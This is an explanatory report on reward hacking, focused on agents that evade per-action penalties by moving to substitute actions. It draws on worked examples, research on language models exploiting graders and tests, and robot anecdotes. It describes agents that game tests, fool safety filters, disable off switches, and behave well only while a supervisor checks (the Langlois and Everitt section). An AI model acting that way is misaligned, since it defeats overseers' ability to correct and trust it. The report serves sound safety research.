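# How AI agents escape per-action penalties by reclassifying what they do

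## What does it mean to escape a penalty by reclassifying an action?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as moving a robot arm, searching the web or editing files. Some actions use money or time, and some can do damage, so designers often penalize them, for example by subtracting a little from the agent's score for each web search or deleted file. Such a penalty applies to a category of action. If the agent can get nearly the same result through an action in another category, it can avoid the penalty and still spend the money or do the damage. In this report, reclassification means escaping a penalty in this way.

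The problem arises mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

### How an agent learns from reward

OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. An agent acts in an environment, and the state is a complete description of that environment at a given moment, though the agent often sees only part of it. When the agent takes one of the valid actions, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the current state is. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a trained neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

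*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The robot tries many behaviours without being shown how to carry a mug, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely.

Language models fit the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), treats the prompt plus the text written so far as the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and the model itself as the policy. The reward usually comes once, at the end, for instance a 1 if the final answer is right. GRPO, a widely used training method for these models, samples a group of rollouts for the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Because it uses only the scores, GRPO reinforces a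 high-scoring rollout just as much if it scored well for a bad reason.

For agents that use tools, a coarser description is more convenient. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a whole tool call, meaning a request to run an outside function with certain arguments, as a single action. The designer decides what counts as an action, so the same behaviour can be two hundred actions if each token counts as one, or a single action if the whole call does.

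### Prices, budgets and bans

A designer who wants less of some type of action can put a price on it. The general form in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* is

task reward − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much success the designer will trade for savings, and the cost may be the number of calls, the delay, the fees or the risk. A per-action penalty is the simple case in which the cost is a count of actions of a named type. The price need not start with the first action. At IBM Research, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, take the number of calls in a reference solution, add half as many again as slack, and penalise only the excess, in proportion to the allowance. A task that needs four calls gets an allowance of six. A model that makes nine calls has overspent by half its allowance, and loses half of whatever the designer set as the full penalty.

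A budget is a hard limit. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the reward equals the quality of the answer if the total cost of all actions stays within the budget, and zero otherwise. Other designs stop the agent at the limit. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), several recent training methods limit tool use by capping the number of calls per rollout. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines a budget with a per-action penalty, penalizing every call and capping the total at 20. Under a budget alone, an extra action carries no penalty up to the limit and a severe one just past it, whereas a per-action penalty applies to every action it covers.

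A ban makes an action unavailable. While a language model generates text, software can block every token that would break a required format, as Yang and colleagues describe. Bans on agents already in use are more often permission rules. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, a rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only the calls that match a pattern.

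All of these need a carefully written counting rule, which decides what falls under the restriction. Abdelaziz and colleagues count calls rather than steps, because one step may contain three parallel calls, and a model that correctly made all three would otherwise appear to have made too many. Ye and colleagues count a call twice if it repeats an earlier one. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, a submitted program counts as one tool call even if it combines many operations. A separate budget limits the simulated seconds of robot motion, so combining operations in one program reduces the number of calls but not the motion time. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command, and Anthropic's documentation warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

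Every counting rule draws a line somewhere, and two actions with almost the same effect can end up on opposite sides of it, even when the line is chosen carefully, as it was in these cases.

### The three conditions

An agent escapes a charge by reclassification when all of the following hold:

1. The charge depends on the category into which the counting rule puts an action.
2. A substitute, meaning another action or sequence of actions with nearly the same result, lies in a category with a lower charge or none, and the agent uses it.
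3. The cost or harm that led the designer to set the charge remains.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a disk. It earns 10 points once enough space is free and loses 1 point for every file it deletes, because the designer wants to protect what the files contain. If it deletes five old files to make room, it gets 10 − 5 = 5 points. If it instead overwrites each one with an empty file of the same name, it destroys the same contents and frees practically the same space, but gets the full 10 points because the penalty applies only to deletions and an overwrite counts as an edit.

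An agent can meet all three conditions without understanding the penalty or intending to evade it. For example, a policy that drifted towards overwriting because overwriting happened to score well meets them.

The third condition is awkward because it depends on the designer's reason for the penalty, which the penalty itself doesn't include. Suppose the designer penalised deletions only because the delete command was slow on that machine. If overwriting were quick, it would then be a good solution rather than reclassification, even though the agent's behaviour and score would be identical in both cases.

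When a penalty or a budget shapes the reward, reclassification is a kind of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Dharna and colleagues mention a robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter, which could hide things in the wrong cabinets. The classic case is a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent above human players without finishing the race. That agent had no penalty to escape and exploited how the game awarded points, whereas reclassification exploits the boundary of a penalised category. It closely resembles what writers on AI alignment call the "nearest unblocked strategy".

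### What reclassification is not

Often a substitute is what the designer hoped for. If the disk agent compresses the five files or moves them to an archive, it avoids the deletion penalty and the contents survive, so the third condition fails. Likewise, a model that is penalized for each web search and learns to answer easy questions correctly from memory has responded to the penalty as intended. Tax economists make the same distinction. *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* (Stiglitz, 1986) separates pure tax shelters, which exploit differences in tax treatment, from "tax-preferred activities" such as oil and gas.

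In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a designer corrects one fault in a reward. They ask whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the pressure of training moved onto another unwanted feature. A correction succeeds outright if quality rises and no other unwanted feature shifts. If another one shifts and quality fails to rise, they call it bias substitution. If quality falls without any such shift, the correction went too far. The same two questions apply to reclassification, though the match is loose because the features they study are properties of text, such as length or expressed confidence, rather than kinds of action.

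An agent can also give up. If the penalty in the disk example rises to 3 points per deletion, deleting brings 10 − 15 = −5 and doing nothing brings 0, so an agent that knows no substitute will leave the disk full. This avoids the harm but fails the second condition, because the agent no longer achieves the result. Ye and colleagues point out that a penalty on tool calls always allows this degenerate solution, in which the model makes no calls. They give a failed run credit only for the evidence it gathered, so an idle run gets nothing unless its answer happens to be right. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that a strong penalty early in training may also discourage a policy from trying tools before it has learned when they help. Giving up lowers the success rate, but reclassification can leave the success rate high and the count of penalized actions low, so it looks like efficiency on those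 two figures alone.

Reclassifying an action differs from tampering with the reward record. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reserve the term "reward tampering" for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and exclude merely gaming a reward function. A tampering disk agent would delete the five files and then erase the entries from the log. The agent that overwrites the files leaves the log alone, and the log accurately shows that it made no deletions. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, a model can tamper by editing the file that tests its solution so that it falsely passes. Comparing the files before and after exposes that edit, but no such check exposes an overwrite that the rules allow.

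Gaming and tampering also have different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a better reward can in principle fix gaming, but an agent that tampers bypasses or changes the reward, however well the designer wrote it.

Relabeling is hard to distinguish from tampering when the agent itself fills in the field from which the counter reads the category. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering when an agent improperly influences the information that reaches the reward function, and a false entry in that field comes close to this. A workable rule is to call it tampering if the agent alters the counter or its stored records, and a change of label if the agent only enters a misleading name.

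### The forms it takes

The disk agent can illustrate the whole range, with small changes to the counting rule:

- Swapping to another category: the agent overwrites the files instead of deleting them.
- Splitting: the charge applies only to deletions above a certain size, so the agent removes the data in smaller pieces.
- Bundling: each command costs one point, so the agent writes a single script that deletes everything.
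- Omitting or deferring: the agent lets the files' protection lapse so that a nightly clean-up erases them, or waits to delete them until the counting period is over.
- Delegating: the agent has a second program, which pays no charge, delete the files.
- Changing only the label: the agent runs the same deletion under a name that the counter files as maintenance.

Whether splitting or bundling lowers the penalty depends on the counting rule. A flat penalty per action favours large actions, while a penalty that applies only above a certain size favours small ones. Omission differs from giving up because the files still disappear, although the agent refrains from the penalised action in both cases.

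Several of these forms have counterparts in tax planning. Stiglitz reduces income tax avoidance to three principles: postponing the tax, shifting income between people who face different rates, and converting income into a kind that is taxed less. These correspond to deferring, delegating and swapping, and many real schemes combine them. He also argues that in a perfect capital market an astute taxpayer could avoid all tax on income from capital. He attributes the tax that governments do collect on it to imperfect markets and to taxpayers who are less astute than the theory assumes. Agents face both kinds of limit, because a substitute action may be hard to carry out or the policy may never have encountered it.

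## Why does charging for an action push an agent towards substitutes?

Charging for one action lowers it in the agent's ranking but doesn't change the order of the others. If the charged action loses the top spot, the agent switches to the runner-up, even if that does the same damage. A bigger charge can do little about this because it still applies only to the original action.

### One example in full

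Suppose the disk agent has four options. Action A deletes old files, which is quick and earns 10 points. Action B overwrites them with empty files, which takes slightly longer and earns 9. Action C compresses them, which is slower still and earns 7. Doing nothing earns 0. A and B each do 4 units of harm because they destroy the files' contents, while C and doing nothing do none. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring option chooses A.

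Suppose the designer charges for A alone. Once the charge exceeds 1 point, B earns the agent more than A, so it switches to B. Raising the charge on deletion further, even to a million points, will not make this agent compress the files, because B still earns 9 points and C only 7. The designer is also worse off than with no charge, because the harm is still 4 and the agent now does the task 1 point less well.

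Charging for A and B by name works once the charge exceeds 3 points, because A then scores lower than C. Charging for the harm itself works at any rate above 0.75 points per unit of harm, because the charge for A's 4 units then exceeds its 3-point lead over C.

| Charge | A | B | C | Nothing | Agent's choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0 | A | 4 |
| 2 on A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 | B | 4 |
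| 2 on A and on B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | A | 4 |
| 4 on A and on B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | C | 0 |
| 1 per unit of harm | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | C | 0 |

The last two rows are identical until the agent has an option that nobody listed. Suppose it can also move the files to a temporary folder that the system empties overnight, which scores 8.5 and does the same 4 units of harm. If only A and B are charged by name, the agent takes this new option, since 8.5 is more than the 7 it gets for compressing. With a charge of 1 per unit of harm, the new option scores only 4.5, so the agent still compresses. However, charging for consequences requires someone to measure them.

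The result also depends on the reward for C, the harmless option. If that reward had been 9.5, any charge above 0.5 on A alone would have moved the agent to C. A charge on a single action therefore works only when the next-best option is harmless.

### An agent that plays the odds

A trained policy rarely picks the best option every time. In a common model, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff), so each extra point of payoff multiplies an action's odds by about 2.7. Theorists use the same form for language models. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats training on human preferences as reweighting a model's outputs by exp(Q/λ), where Q is how acceptable an output really is and a larger λ makes the reweighting gentler. If the reward partly tracks an irrelevant feature, the reweighting includes a further factor. The paper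 gives an example in which training then lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward had looked like a good predictor.

With no charge, the exp(payoff) policy chooses A about 71% of the time and B about 26%, so about 96% of its choices are harmful. A charge of 5 on A cuts A to about 2% but raises B to 87%, so harmful choices fall only to about 88%.

Under the exponential rule, the odds of B against C depend only on the 2-point gap between them, so they stay at about 7.4 to 1 whatever the charge on A. Of every 100 choices that shift away from A, 88 go to B and 12 to C, so even an infinite charge on A would leave 88% of choices harmful. If the designer puts the charge of 5 on both A and B, or charges 1.25 per unit of harm, the harmful share drops to about 16%.

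A policy also starts training with habits, which the model can include by multiplying each action's weight by how often the untrained policy tries it. Suppose the policy initially tries B a hundredth as often as each of the other options. A charge of 5 on A alone then cuts harmful choices from about 95% to 17%, and a designer who checked at this point would conclude that the charge worked. But if further training makes the policy four times as sensitive to payoff, it chooses B about 97% of the time under the same charge.

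### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, made the general argument with a story. Programmers build an AI to make people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedules, and it starts planning to invent a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs of any kind, and it plans to pay humans to do it instead.

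When a penalty blocks an agent's best route to a goal, the agent will search again by the same standard. Whatever made the blocked option score well probably makes similar options score well too, so the agent tends to choose the old option with the smallest change that avoids the penalty. Yudkowsky gives the example of people and companies, who often respond to a legal ban on a profitable scheme with one that barely complies.

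The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that will find a similar option when one is blocked. It also assumes that the options are too many and too varied for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer could ban the centre square and check that no other square is a close substitute, but nobody can do that for all the ways to affect a person's brain. Finally, it assumes that the designers lack an exact statement of what they value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to patch how it evaluates positions.

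In terms of the example, Yudkowsky claims that real problems are full of options like B and the temporary folder, which have high payoffs and do the same harm. This is plausible when the payoff and the harm have the same cause, as when destroying files frees the space. It is less plausible when the harm is a side effect that a slightly different method avoids.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with most of this but thought reasonable people would not build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus ad hoc penalties for known bad solutions, because it was so plainly unworkable. Yudkowsky doubted that the alternatives would escape the problem. Designers have continued to add such penalties, though for modest aims. Abdelaziz and colleagues, for example, penalize excess tool calls.

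### Which substitute training finds

"Nearest" suggests that the agent moves to whatever most resembles the blocked action, but recent experiments on language models point to something more specific. They study loopholes in a grader rather than charges on a type of action, but closing one loophole and observing what the policy does next is a close analogue.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a second language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept junk, like a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 kinds of junk, the researchers calculated an "exposure" by multiplying how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the kind that had the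 highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

They then repeated four runs with a rule blocking one kind of junk. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different kind and continued to do so. In the other two, they blocked the kind that the policy had exploited, and it switched to the kind ranked second by exposure in one run and third in the other. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps in 300-step runs.

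An agent may adopt another substitute after the first. In six runs a second kind of junk took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. This resembles the policy that rarely tried B, in that habit decides what the agent exploits early and payoff matters more as training goes on. However, the setting was artificial because the researchers had planted the junk in the model's earlier training data. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

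*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports similar movement in a model trained to write programs. The tests had three holes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. Once the model was exploiting these holes on about 40% of tasks, the researchers made copies of it and closed two of the three holes for each copy, without telling the model. Sixty steps later, the hole still open accounted for 85 to 91% of each copy's exploits, and the copies were using it on roughly half of tasks or more.

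Another copy got its reward from a complete set of tests, which is closer to penalizing the harm itself. Its exploits fell from 40% of tasks to 3%. When the researchers brought back the old tests, exploitation returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time, so the better reward had changed the model's behavior without removing what it had learned about the gaps in the old tests.

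### How exact a reward has to be

One answer is to set every charge correctly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how demanding that is. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the agent trains on. They call the pair hackable if some change of policy strictly raises the expected proxy reward and strictly lowers the expected true reward.

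Suppose the designer thinks each unit of harm is as bad as losing 1 point. The true values are then 6 for A, 5 for B, 7 for C and 0 for doing nothing. A charge on A alone is hackable at any level, because the proxy always ranks B (9) above C (7), when C is actually better. Applying the same charge to both A and B is safe anywhere from 3 to 9 points, meaning it never puts any two of the four options in the wrong order. At 3.5, for example, the proxy values are 6.5, 5.5, 7 and 0.

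This no longer holds once the agent may choose at random. Always choosing A has a true value of 6, while choosing C nine times in ten and otherwise doing nothing has a true value of 6.3. Under the 3.5-point charge, A scores 6.5 and the mixture still scores 6.3, so the proxy ranks A higher. Only a charge of exactly 4 on both actions removes every reversal of this kind.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. If all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The proof treats a policy's expected return as a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Those weights can vary smoothly in every direction, so if two rewards disagree at all,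 some small change of policy will raise one and lower the other.

The result still holds when only policies with close to the best possible return are considered, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, because both sets still allow small variations in every direction. It changes for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random, where there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable.

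A safe reward can be hard to find. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for cleaning only the attic is not, because it would then get more reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. With the 3.5-point charge, C is the best choice under both rewards, so a fully trained agent would do no harm even though the pair is formally hackable. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that comes from the reward alone and covers every policy the agent might pass through in training. They conclude that designers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimization. In the disk example, limiting the policies means taking B away, and a designer who knew about B could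 just as well have charged for it.

### Paying for one task among several

Economists faced a version of this problem in designing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying for one draws effort away from the rest. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who may neglect whatever the tests leave out. In the extreme case where the worker finds all effort equally tiring, the worker puts all of it into the better-paid task, even if the difference in pay rates is small. A charge on deletions acts as a negative pay rate, which makes every uncharged action more attractive by comparison.

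An employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of output and a worker who responds strongly to incentives, because higher pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer can also restrict what else the worker may do on the job.

The fixed wage does not carry over well to reinforcement learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage still do a reasonable amount of work. If a policy gets the same reward for everything it does, training would not change its behaviour. The closest equivalent is to keep the trained policy near its earlier behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour was acceptable.

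### Do more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more?

If agents find substitutes by searching for them, agents that search better should find more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards, in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari shooting game. As the agents got larger, the true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

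In one traffic case, the reward was average speed, but the real aim was short commutes. Small networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic at speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck there.

Three of the nine rewards penalized a type of action, with mixed results. Larger agents did worse on the true reward when the penalty for changing lanes was too low, but not when the penalty for accelerating was too low. In the shooting game, Pan and colleagues penalized agents for firing and rewarded them for staying alive. Larger networks fired less, flew better and scored more points, so the penalty did not hurt their performance. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

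When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, their proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell, perhaps because finer control gave them more ways to reach the same score.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on how a language model's size affects reward hacking. In the programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues, exploitation rose from 8% of tasks at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend in models that had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Under a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals, hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues,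 2026) reports no effect of size in models trained on medical questions with a weak checklist-based grader. At 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, about 39% of the newly earned credit was undeserved at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

Comparisons between finished models also disagree. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written task, so they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though never zero. That gap is an imperfect measure of exploitation, since a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it writes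 buggy programs.

Finished models also differ in much more than size, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, does not infer any effect of scale from comparing them. It cites a more controlled comparison from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents with tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time, while a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. In that family, at least, the kind of training made a large difference.

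The A/B/C example suggests why a larger agent could be either more or less likely to substitute. A more capable agent is more likely to discover B, but it may also be better at C. If it learns to compress files so well that C earns a reward of 9.5, a modest charge on A is enough to make it choose C. Some of the evidence fits the idea that substitution depends on how hard the honest route is for the agent compared with the substitute. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the policy seldom solved honestly, where an accepted junk answer was often the only rewarded one in its group and so was strongly reinforced. In SpecBench, the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program the agent had to write. However, none of these language-model experiments charged for a type of action, so they support the idea only by analogy.

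## What cases are known from robots and simulated worlds?

Stories of agents that got around a limit on their movements are older than language models. Many appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains. Anyone can submit an entry, and most entries are only a sentence or two long, so the strength of a case depends on its original source.

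### Three robots

In the oldest of the three cases, a robot built from a Lego Mindstorms kit had to follow a track and earned reward for staying on it. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned to go backwards along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track forward around a curve. The lack of a reverse action amounted to a ban on reversing, but the robot reversed by combining two permitted actions. This would work if each turn ran one wheel backwards, because the rotations would cancel out while the backward movement added up.

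The original source, *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004), describes running Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, on board a physical robot for two tasks. The description of the reversing comes from the list, which credits it to Vamplew, who ran the experiment, but gives no figures. The case meets the first two conditions for reclassification because the restriction depended on how the designer had divided movement into actions, and the robot found a substitute for the missing reverse action. The third condition is doubtful. Shuttling along a straight section defeats the purpose of a track-following robot, but the main fault was a reward for staying on the track rather than for making progress, and Vamplew may have left out a reverse action just to keep the robot simple.

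The vacuum robot fits the definition much better, but the evidence for it is very thin. A hobbyist who posts on Twitter as Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, rewarding it for speed and penalizing it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because a Roomba has no bumpers on the back. The hobbyist wanted to discourage collisions, but the penalty applied only to bumper presses, so the robot could back into things without being penalized.

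*Specification Gaming Examples* traces this story to a single tweet, found through a Tumblr blog. The tweet doesn't include the training method or a count of collisions, and readers have to infer that the robot still bumped into things. The mechanism is plausible, since a reward for speed and a sensor that covers only one side would push any competent learner in this direction. But the story is an anecdote, so it is useful as an illustration and not as evidence.

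The case of the six-legged robot is the best documented but the least closely related to this report's topic. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes an effort to make a robot that could keep walking after damage to its legs. The team first used an evolutionary algorithm to build a large collection of gaits in simulation. The algorithm sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait it found for each combination of contact times. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, the team had assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

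The team had not penalized the robot for putting its feet down, and they did not object to it walking on its elbows. They wanted a variety of gaits, and this one might help a robot with broken feet. The case resembles reclassification because the rule for counting contact with the ground covered feet but not elbows. If a designer had penalized footsteps to protect a delicate floor, the same gait would have avoided the penalty and still scratched the floor.

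### Simulations with a gap in the price

Some simulated cases on the list did involve a penalty. In an artificial-life simulation that Yaeger described in 1994, creatures needed energy to survive but used none in giving birth. One species evolved to sit still, mate and eat its own children. Birth supplied food without using the energy that other activities required, although it is a stretch to call the outcome a harm that Yaeger had designed the energy rules to prevent.

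A 1998 experiment by Feldt meets that third condition more clearly. An evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, and the simulator recorded them as zero. The program got a perfect score for landings that would have been disastrous. It exploited a bug in the measurement rather than a boundary between types of action, so the case shows that a penalty for consequences can also fail if the consequences are measured incorrectly.

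In the same year, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around the goal. The fault was the missing penalty, so this isn't a case of an agent escaping one.

All three cases come from published research, so they are better evidence than the vacuum robot. But people add cases to such a list because they are striking, and nobody submits the penalties that worked, so the list shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

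### When a supervisor overrides the action

A controlled comparison can show whether a different learning method would have avoided the problem. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares learning methods when a supervisor replaces the agent's chosen action with another. The paper cites a case close to reclassification. Saunders and colleagues (2018) used a trained filter to block dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

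The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov Decision Process, combines the familiar states, actions and rewards (R) with the probability of reaching each next state after an action and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt add one element to get a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process:

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a supervisor, this is simply the probability that the policy gives to a. A supervisor who forbids an action sets its probability to zero and scales up the others to compensate. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave somewhere else before letting it act.

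An agent can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also pick an action, or shape its policy, to avoid triggering the override, and they call this tendency an adversarial policy incentive.

One experiment tested four learning algorithms in a tiny world with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent reaches reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort,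 which earns −3.

The table shows the learned policies, which were the same in all 100 training runs. The average rewards are derived from the rules above and exclude the effect of random actions that agents take while learning. An agent with an honest policy would choose reality, complete the task in both places and average 1.8.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
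|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but forced to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa moved to the place where the supervisor didn't intervene. The evolution strategy behaved well during the check and exploited the flaw where doing so gave the most reward.

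### Why the update rule matters

Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move one estimate towards

R + γ × (the estimated value of the next state).

The three algorithms update the estimate for the action that actually happened. When the supervisor turns "exploit" into "abort", the −3 lowers the estimate for aborting and does not change the estimate for exploiting. Because these agents occasionally try random actions, the supervisor's check sometimes finds a harmless action, and the real exploit goes through and earns 3. All three algorithms therefore continue to rate exploiting as the best action in reality, however often the supervisor stops it.

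The three algorithms differ in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the highest action-value estimate in that state, so it values reality at 3, as if the exploit will succeed. Virtual Sarsa samples an action from the agent's own policy, which will usually be "exploit" as well. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed next, which is usually "abort", so it values reality at close to −3 and chooses simulation. Once there, it compares 1 point for exploiting with 0 for completing the task, without accounting for the fact that exploiting in simulation causes the supervisor to intervene in reality.

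The evolution strategy keeps no estimates for individual actions. It tries variations of the whole policy and favours those with a higher total reward, so it favours any behaviour that raises the total, including passing the supervisor's check. It needed orders of magnitude more training than the others to find its policy.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, as long as they keep trying every action in every state. The proof covers algorithms that store their estimates in a table, not neural networks. Leike, Martic and colleagues had suggested in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that how an algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is currently following. The proof corrects this explanation, because Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy and still ignores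 overrides.

Of the four results, the evolution strategy's is the closest to reclassification, because the supervisor's test classifies its policy as safe while the policy does the prohibited thing in reality. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a similar case from evolving computer programs, citing Wilke and colleagues (2001). A researcher tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and hold back their copying during it. When the researcher randomised the test's inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, which let some of them pass the test.

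Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best of the four for safety, even though they earn the least, because their repeated failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious. According to the appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, these two algorithms and Empirical Sarsa all began with the honest policy because of how they broke ties, and training then moved them to policies that earned less.

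An algorithm that ignores interventions on its actions also ignores damage to itself, as two small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues show. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can fix the whisky case by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one that was carried out, so that the drunkenness counts as part of the environment. This works only when the change to the action depends only on the policy's choice in the current state.

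All four algorithms respond to a penalty because it enters the reward, R, but Q-learning ignores an override. If the learning algorithm ignores overrides, a designer has some reason to block an action without also penalizing it. The drawback is that the agent never learns to do without the blocked action, and will take it as soon as the supervisor is gone.

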